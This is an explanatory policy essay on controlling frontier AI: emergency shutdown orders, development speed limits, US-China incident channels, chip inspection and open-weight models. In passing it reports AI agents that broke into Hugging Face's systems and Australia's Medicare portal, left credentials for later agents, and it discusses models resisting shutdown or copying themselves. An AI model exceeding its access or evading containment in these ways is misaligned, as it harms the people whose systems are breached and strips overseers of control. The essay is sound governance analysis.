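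Including loss of human control is valuable because officials wouldn't have to wait for deaths or $1 billion in damage. Even so, the power would probably have made no difference in July. While the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, neither OpenAI nor California knew there was a problem. By the time OpenAI worked out what had happened, it was already containing the agents itself. An emergency order is useful when the state knows of a danger and the developer won't act on it, and the state can know only if monitoring, inspection and reporting work.

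### What has to exist before an order

A shutdown order works only if the developer can carry it out. Under the California plan, developers would prepare with their cloud providers to stop training, disable agents and restrict access to systems, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Independent experts would regularly test these arrangements and check that models couldn't resist a shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers.

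Stopping the agents may not be enough, since in July some of them left behind key material that later agents used. A developer therefore needs a current list of where its agents are running and what credentials they hold, and a way to revoke those credentials quickly. Someone with authority to stop an expensive run must also be on duty at all hours.

A regulator that must choose the least restrictive measure can still order only what the developer is able to do. Anthropic, for example, had to suspend Fable 5 for everyone because it couldn't separate one group of users from another. A company whose only control is an off switch will get the harshest order every time, which gives developers a good reason to build finer controls in advance.

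Bureau of AI also advises companies to record how long a shutdown would take and what would stop working. They should then rehearse the shutdown, first on paper and later with a live drill where possible. A hospital or bank may depend on the model, and if nobody knows what a shutdown would break, officials may hesitate too long before ordering one.

California nearly adopted such a requirement in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). It would have required developers to be able to carry out a prompt and full shutdown before they began to train a covered model. That timing was sensible because a model can become dangerous during training, well before its release. After the hacking incidents, Newsom asked state agencies how to require a "kill switch", as CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California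 agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Governments need to prepare too. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) from the research institute RAND, found that governments had no common framework for analysing loss of control or responding to it. Experts didn't agree on which abilities could lead to it or what the best warning signs were. Developers' safety frameworks had no consistent way of escalating a risk and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response, so officials could receive a good report and still not know whether to treat the incident as an emergency.

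In a study published in July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face attack, Somani and colleagues urged governments to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also recommended that governments track computing resources, consider compulsory reporting, and coordinate across industries and countries, and that developers set and rehearse escalation rules. They warned that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, and that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough. California's plan would fill some of the gaps, notably in reporting and containment, but legislators would still have to define the threshold for an emergency.

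### Amodei's five principles

Emergency orders deal with a danger that somebody has already recognised. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants rules that also slow developers down before an emergency. His essay of 30 November proposes five principles for legislation:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and of using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
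2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators would judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate and worked as described.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human taking part.
5. Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds if its safeguards hadn't improved to match. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes this as tying the pace of development to progress on safety.

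Federal law would set minimum requirements, and states could impose stricter ones in most areas. Developers would remain liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with the new rules. Lawsuits like California's would therefore still be possible.

Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* describes a speed limit that Amodei suggests for AI development. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helped to build the next one.

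A simple model shows what the wait could do. If a developer needs b days to build a successor with the newest model's help, and must first wait w days, then

generations per year = 365 ÷ (b + w)

The building times below are invented.

| Days to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
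| 5 | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The wait makes a modest difference while each generation of models takes months to build. If AI cut that time to days, a 60-day wait would limit the developer to about six generations a year, however quickly it could build them. A 14-day wait would still allow 19 in the table's fastest case, which is too many for anyone to study properly.

The effect would be weaker than the table suggests, because the developer could keep using its older models during the wait. If an older model were almost as good at research as the new one, the wait would barely slow the developer's research. A developer could also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, so that no model counted as "significantly" more capable than the one before it. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed its wait.

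### Anthropic's own delays and California's cap

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on its own models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that safety research is exempt. The exemption makes sense, since the newest model may be the best tool for finding its own faults, but it leaves a loophole. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and the developer would decide whether to label it safety research.

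Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model by six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic has also delayed the internal deployment of a frontier model, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, and is moving staff from capabilities teams to safety work.

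Amodei calls a six-week wait "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For the same reason, he wants a law that would make a developer's American rivals wait too.

Under the proposals in California's report, the state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. Unlike a waiting period, a cap on computing power would also cover older models. But inspectors would have to separate computing that automates research from computing that helps an engineer write code, which may be difficult when AI already writes most of a developer's code. A waiting period is easier to check because inspectors need to know only when training ended and when the model first worked on a successor, and access logs can show both.

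Some researchers doubt that self-improvement calls for special rules. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control, and cites the growing amount of code its engineers produce with AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa replies, in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that more AI-written code shows the technology is helpful and that he doesn't "really see the cause for concern". He is right that lines of code are a weak measure of progress. If he is also right that no rapid acceleration is coming, a 60-day wait would do little good and fairly little harm, as the top row of the table suggests.

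### Too weak, or too powerful

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short. He says in Common Dreams that nothing in Amodei's plan "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". A developer that now takes four months to produce each successor could still go from three generations a year to five or six, which partly supports his claim. An agency could extend the wait, but only if it noticed the acceleration and was willing to act. Sanders, who wants a ban, compares the plan to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff.

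The blogger thezvi supports the requirements for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators but doesn't see what would make them effective. He doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote a framework to satisfy SB 53 in addition to its own safety policy. This objection applies less to the speed limit and the power to block a model, since both forbid something specific.

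Other critics worry about the regulator. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, calling the plan "Skynet with a press office." He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off.

There is some evidence for this worry. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) says the Pentagon did so in response to the company's efforts to limit how the government could use its models. Three months later, the Commerce Department had Anthropic's flagship model switched off. The two decisions may have been unrelated, but the Commerce Department explained so little that outsiders can't tell.

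The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* accepts that a real AI emergency might require emergency powers, but argues that legislators should limit those powers in advance. Many state laws were written for floods and enemy attacks, and some let a governor suspend regulations or commandeer private property after any "man-made" disaster. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Michigan's highest court struck down a law that let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely. Pennsylvania voters later capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. The paper recommends requiring objective, verifiable findings before a governor can act, and says that neither public anxiety nor a developer's unexamined warning should be enough.

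An automatic expiry date would improve California's plan. Under the plan, officials would have to lift an order when the danger had passed, but they would also judge whether it had. If the order lapsed after 21 days unless a judge renewed it, officials would have to keep justifying it. A waiting period that applies to every developer is harder to abuse than an order against one company, although an agency with power to extend it could still favour one developer.

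### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose that a regulator is thinking of delaying one model. The delay would cost $10 billion in lost benefits, and the catastrophe it might prevent would do $100 trillion of harm. Both figures are illustrative. By the same test as for any other policy, the delay pays if

p > C ÷ (f × H)

where C and H are again the cost and the harm, p is the probability that this model causes the catastrophe if nobody delays it, and f is the share of that risk that the delay removes. If the delay removes all of the risk, f is 1 and the delay pays above a probability of 1 in 10,000.

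A delay would rarely remove all the risk. The developer might not find the fault, or a rival might release an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

| Share of the risk removed | Delay pays if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| all | 1 in 10,000 |
| half | 1 in 5,000 |
| a tenth | 1 in 1,000 |
| a hundredth | 1 in 100 |

If a delay is only a tenth as effective at reducing the risk, the regulator needs to believe that the model is ten times as dangerous before the delay is worth ordering. It should therefore ask what the developer will do with the time. Six weeks in which staff repair a known weakness could easily be worth more than six months in which nobody knows what to look for.

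The size of the harm matters just as much. The same $10 billion delay would cost more than it saved if it prevented only a single $1.4 billion incident, even one that was certain to happen. A regulator should order repairs if it expects only contained failures, but it can justify a long delay to prevent an irreversible loss of control, even if the probability is quite low.

The probability in this calculation is for one model over its whole period of use. It is easily confused with a failure rate per test run, because both can be "1 in 10,000". If an agent does something unsanctioned in 1 run out of 10,000 and the developer runs it 10 million times in total, it will misbehave about 1,000 times. If one such failure in a billion would lead to a catastrophe, the model's overall risk is about 1 in a million, and the delay isn't worth $10 billion. If one failure in a million would, the overall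 risk is about 1 in 1,000, and the delay is worth $10 billion if it removes more than a tenth of the risk.

The test result is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how often a small failure would grow into a catastrophe. The order should state the regulator's judgement on that point, so that a court or the developer can challenge it.

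## Reaching foreign developers and openly released models

A government can make a company stop a model only if it can punish the company for refusing. It may be unable to punish a developer in another country. It may also be unable to stop a model whose developer has published the weights, because anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's help.

Governments have some power over foreign developers that want to sell to their citizens. The European Commission can take an American or Chinese model off the EU market, for example. But that threat has little effect on a company that sells nothing in Europe, and it doesn't apply to a model that its developer uses only internally.

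### Whether control at home hands over the lead

Opponents of regulation often argue that if the United States slows American developers, Chinese developers will take the lead and build the same dangerous systems. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China, said on 20 November that his country's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

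How much a delay would matter depends on the size of the American lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The estimate is based on benchmark scores, which can overstate the abilities of models trained to do well on them. It also predates the acceleration that Amodei says began in the summer, and a seven-month lead means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster.

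A rough calculation shows what a delay would do to a lead of that size:

lead afterwards = g − d × (1 − s)

Here g is the lead in months, d is how many months of progress the American developers lose, and s is the share of that loss that Chinese developers also suffer because they learn from American models and research. Nobody has measured s, so the table uses two assumed values.

| Delay by all American developers | Progress lost | Lead afterwards if s = 0 | Lead afterwards if s = 0.5 |
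|---|---|---|---|
| six-week pause | 1.4 months | 5.6 months | 6.3 months |
| one year of 60-day waits between models | 4 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| one-year halt | 12 months | China leads by 5 months | 1 month |
| two-year halt | 24 months | China leads by 17 months | China leads by 5 months |

The row on 60-day waits assumes that developers would produce two generations of models a year instead of three, and that each generation brings the same amount of progress.

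Short delays would therefore not use up the lead over China, and inspections and incident reports should slow developers even less. The argument about China is a poor reason to oppose these measures. It applies much more strongly to a slowdown that sets progress back by a year or two, which could use up the whole lead unless China slowed down as well.

People who favour a slowdown reply that China faces the same danger. A Chinese company that lost control of its agents could do great harm in China, and nobody gains much by being first to build a system that nobody can control. President Xi Jinping seems to accept at least some of this. In November he called for China and the United States to coordinate so that AI always stays under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

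This is a good reason to expect China to negotiate, but it doesn't show that China would slow down on its own. Two governments can both fear a disaster and still race, just as two companies can. They may also disagree about how likely the disaster is. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes talks harder.

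The United States could protect its lead by restricting China's supply of chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its limits, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Such restrictions could give American developers some time for safety work, but they could also convince China that any American proposal to slow down is a way of keeping it behind.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

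In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation on AI followed until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held the first session in September as part of trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

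At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one replaces "AI" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". InfoCom noted that the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose.

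Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit in Shenzhen. Veja reported that day that the details of the channel were still to be settled. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. That agreement is worth having, but it covers weapons and wouldn't help if a company's agents escaped from a test. An exchange that Bessent mentioned earlier in the month is more relevant. He expected the two countries to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

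Each government can share through the channel only what it knows. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a law obliging its big AI companies to tell the government when something serious goes wrong. The two governments would also have to settle how bad an incident must be before one alerts the other, and would probably appoint technical staff to handle the alerts.

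Suppose the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had broken into a Chinese government portal instead. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia, and probably no law required it to tell anyone. For most of that time, American officials would have had nothing to send through the channel. Meanwhile, Chinese investigators who traced the intrusion to American servers might have concluded that the US government was responsible.

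The channel may be most valuable for preventing that mistake. But a government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway agent, so China would need some reason to believe the message. A warning would be more convincing if it arrived before the victim noticed anything and included records the victim could check.

Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to a website in either country would be a likely trigger, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's lower threshold seems better, because it would give the two countries some practice before an emergency.

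### The joint statement and the Paris call

Other countries have tried to act without waiting for the United States and China. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, which the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives in full. It has three requests:

- Companies should have transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
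- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that all regions have access to trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call countries together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The first 22 signatories were leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Support had grown to nearly 30 countries by October. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

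The statement isn't binding, creates no agency and leaves its capability thresholds undefined, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It also contains no call to slow down. Its main value is that a large group of governments now agree on what they want from developers.

France then organised its own declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. Six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it on 9 November. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Evaluations are meant to cover loss of control, but the French announcement included no timetable or penalties (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026)).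 The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta didn't sign.

Smaller countries could still have some influence as customers. Canada's ambassador to the UN, David Lametti, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries working with California could use their combined economic power to persuade the largest companies. This might work for released products, since a developer would be reluctant to lose so many buyers. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology doubts that anyone can build an international system for evaluating commercial AI before the United States has one at home. He is probably right, because most of the leading developers are American and only their own government can compel them to let inspectors into their offices.

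### What an international inspector could check

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would personally like a new body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). An AI inspectorate like this would have an advantage over most weapons inspectors, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that very few factories can make.

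Countries could register each AI chip when it leaves the factory and declare where it goes. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare serial numbers with the register. If a country had secretly moved 1% of its declared chips, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Chips smuggled before the register began would not be on it.

**Data centres.** The largest AI data centres use hundreds of megawatts, so satellite images and electricity records should reveal them. Smaller ones are harder to identify. The 10,000 chips that could reach California's threshold in about four months would need roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, or only 14 megawatts in total. From above, the building could look like an ordinary data centre.

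**Training runs.** A developer would declare each large run in advance. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way to check these declarations. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model during training, and the developer would keep a record of the data and settings it used. Inspectors would later repeat a few randomly chosen parts of the training and check whether the fingerprints matched. No one is known to have done this for a frontier model. Even if it worked, it would show only that the chips ran the declared training, which could still produce a misaligned model.

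Inspectors on site could check how the chips are connected, look for undeclared equipment and question staff. To judge alignment or monitoring, they would need the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic, and any government would be reluctant to give that to a rival's citizens. Counting chips reveals much less. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for such limited inspection. For 13 years each side kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories, where they checked what came out without learning how to build it.

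### How far the nuclear comparison holds

| Step | Nuclear safeguards | Equivalent for AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | a country lists its nuclear material and sites | it lists its chips, data centres and large training runs | the same chips run ordinary services |
| Measure | inspectors compare the material with the records; the IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb | inspectors count chips and repeat parts of the training | better methods keep reducing the computation that a dangerous model needs |
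| Seal and watch | seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material | logs show what the chips have been doing | a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place |
| Search for hidden sites | inspectors take swabs and visit at short notice | analysts study satellite images and power use, and insiders report | computation leaves no radioactive traces |
| Respond | the IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council | a new agency could do the same | the United States and China can each veto action |

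The failure in the measurement row is probably the most serious technical one. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, so inspectors know roughly how much they must be able to detect. An AI inspectorate would have to keep lowering its threshold and would end up monitoring more and more ordinary computing.

The IAEA's full inspections are compulsory for countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer. An AI treaty would have to start with those two countries because they have the most advanced developers. In that respect it would be more like a Cold War arms treaty, in which two rivals inspected each other because each wanted to limit the other.

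### A draft treaty with thresholds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a detailed draft in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of training:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ on the later stages of training.
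- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be legal, but the treaty's inspectors would monitor them.
- Owners would have to register any cluster with computing power above that of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and keep it in a monitored facility.

Someone who hid a cluster just below the chip registration limit could break the training limit only very slowly. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running perfectly would take about two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations.

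The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, since otherwise the same number of operations would produce increasingly capable models. This restriction is logical but hard to enforce, because researchers can work out an idea on a whiteboard. It would also require governments to police what scientists study.

The training limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, so the treaty would ban new models on the scale of today's. A government would want it only if it agreed with the institute that superintelligence built with present methods would very likely kill everyone. Less worried governments could use many of the same measures in a milder treaty, declaring large training runs and letting inspectors count chips without limiting training. They could add a limit later, once the inspections have been shown to work. Neither treaty is likely soon, given what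 Trump said in Shenzhen.

### Why nobody can recall an open model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model on their own machines, change it and pass on copies. The developer can't see what they do with it. A court could order the developer to take down the download page, but existing copies would keep working. California's vetoed SB 1047 therefore limited its shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled.

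OpenAI could end the July attack by stopping its own test runs. If the agents had been running an open model on computers around the world, investigators would have had to find each computer. The people running the model might also not have monitored it or wanted to. Most proposals for controlling AI assume that whoever operates a model wants to keep control of it, which may not be true of everyone who downloads one.

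The Paris call has the same problem. Its signatories include Mistral AI, which publishes the weights of many of its models, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). Even if they stop offering a dangerous model, they can't shut down the copies people already have.

Some researchers worry less about open models because the best closed ones are ahead. If a dangerous ability appears first inside a large company, everyone else gets a warning, and defenders can use the stronger models to find and repair weaknesses. How well this works depends on the length of the lead. In 2024 Epoch AI found that open models had trailed the best closed ones by five to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025 it put the average at about three months. That figure is hard to reconcile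 with its estimate of a seven-month lag for Chinese models, since many of the strongest open models are Chinese. A regulator should therefore plan for a lag of anywhere from three months to a year.

Three months is very little time. A delay as long as the 83 days OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach would use up nearly all of it. The warning also helps only if the company that discovers the ability tells somebody and other developers then hold back their own weights.

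### The case for openness, and what to require before release

Open models have advantages, including for safety. Researchers can study their internal workings without a developer's permission, and no company can cut off a critic's access. Critics of Amodei's plans fear that a few companies will control the technology, and openness makes that harder. It also protects users from sudden decisions by a foreign government. When the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a hospital abroad that relied on the model would have lost it overnight, while one that ran an open model on its own computers could have kept using it.

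Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that regulators should look at the marginal risk of an open model, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with closed models and other tools. By that standard, most open models should need no special rules. The exceptions are models near the frontier that can hack or act alone for long periods, because nobody can switch off a model once it is published.

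For those models, a regulator could impose some conditions before release:

- **Test the model without its safeguards.** Users can often remove a model's trained refusals with a little extra training, so assessors should do this themselves and judge what remains.
- **Release it in stages.** The developer could offer the model through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. If a serious fault appeared, it could still withdraw the model.
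- **Leave out dangerous knowledge.** Removing material on biological weapons from the training data makes that knowledge harder to restore. This is less useful against hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.
- **Demand stronger evidence.** A developer that can correct a mistake may reasonably release a model on weaker evidence than one that can't.

After a dangerous model is released, governments could ask hosting sites to remove it and cloud companies to refuse to run it. Running hundreds of capable agents at once takes a lot of computing power, which most people have to rent, so the cloud companies' refusal would limit what a casual user could do. It would be less effective against a state or a criminal group with its own chips.

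None of these conditions would bind a Chinese developer that published its weights from China, and Americans could download the model within minutes. If the United States and China exchange methods for testing models, it would be sensible to start with openly released ones. Each country is exposed to whatever the other's developers publish, and the two could agree on common tests without letting foreign inspectors into their laboratories.
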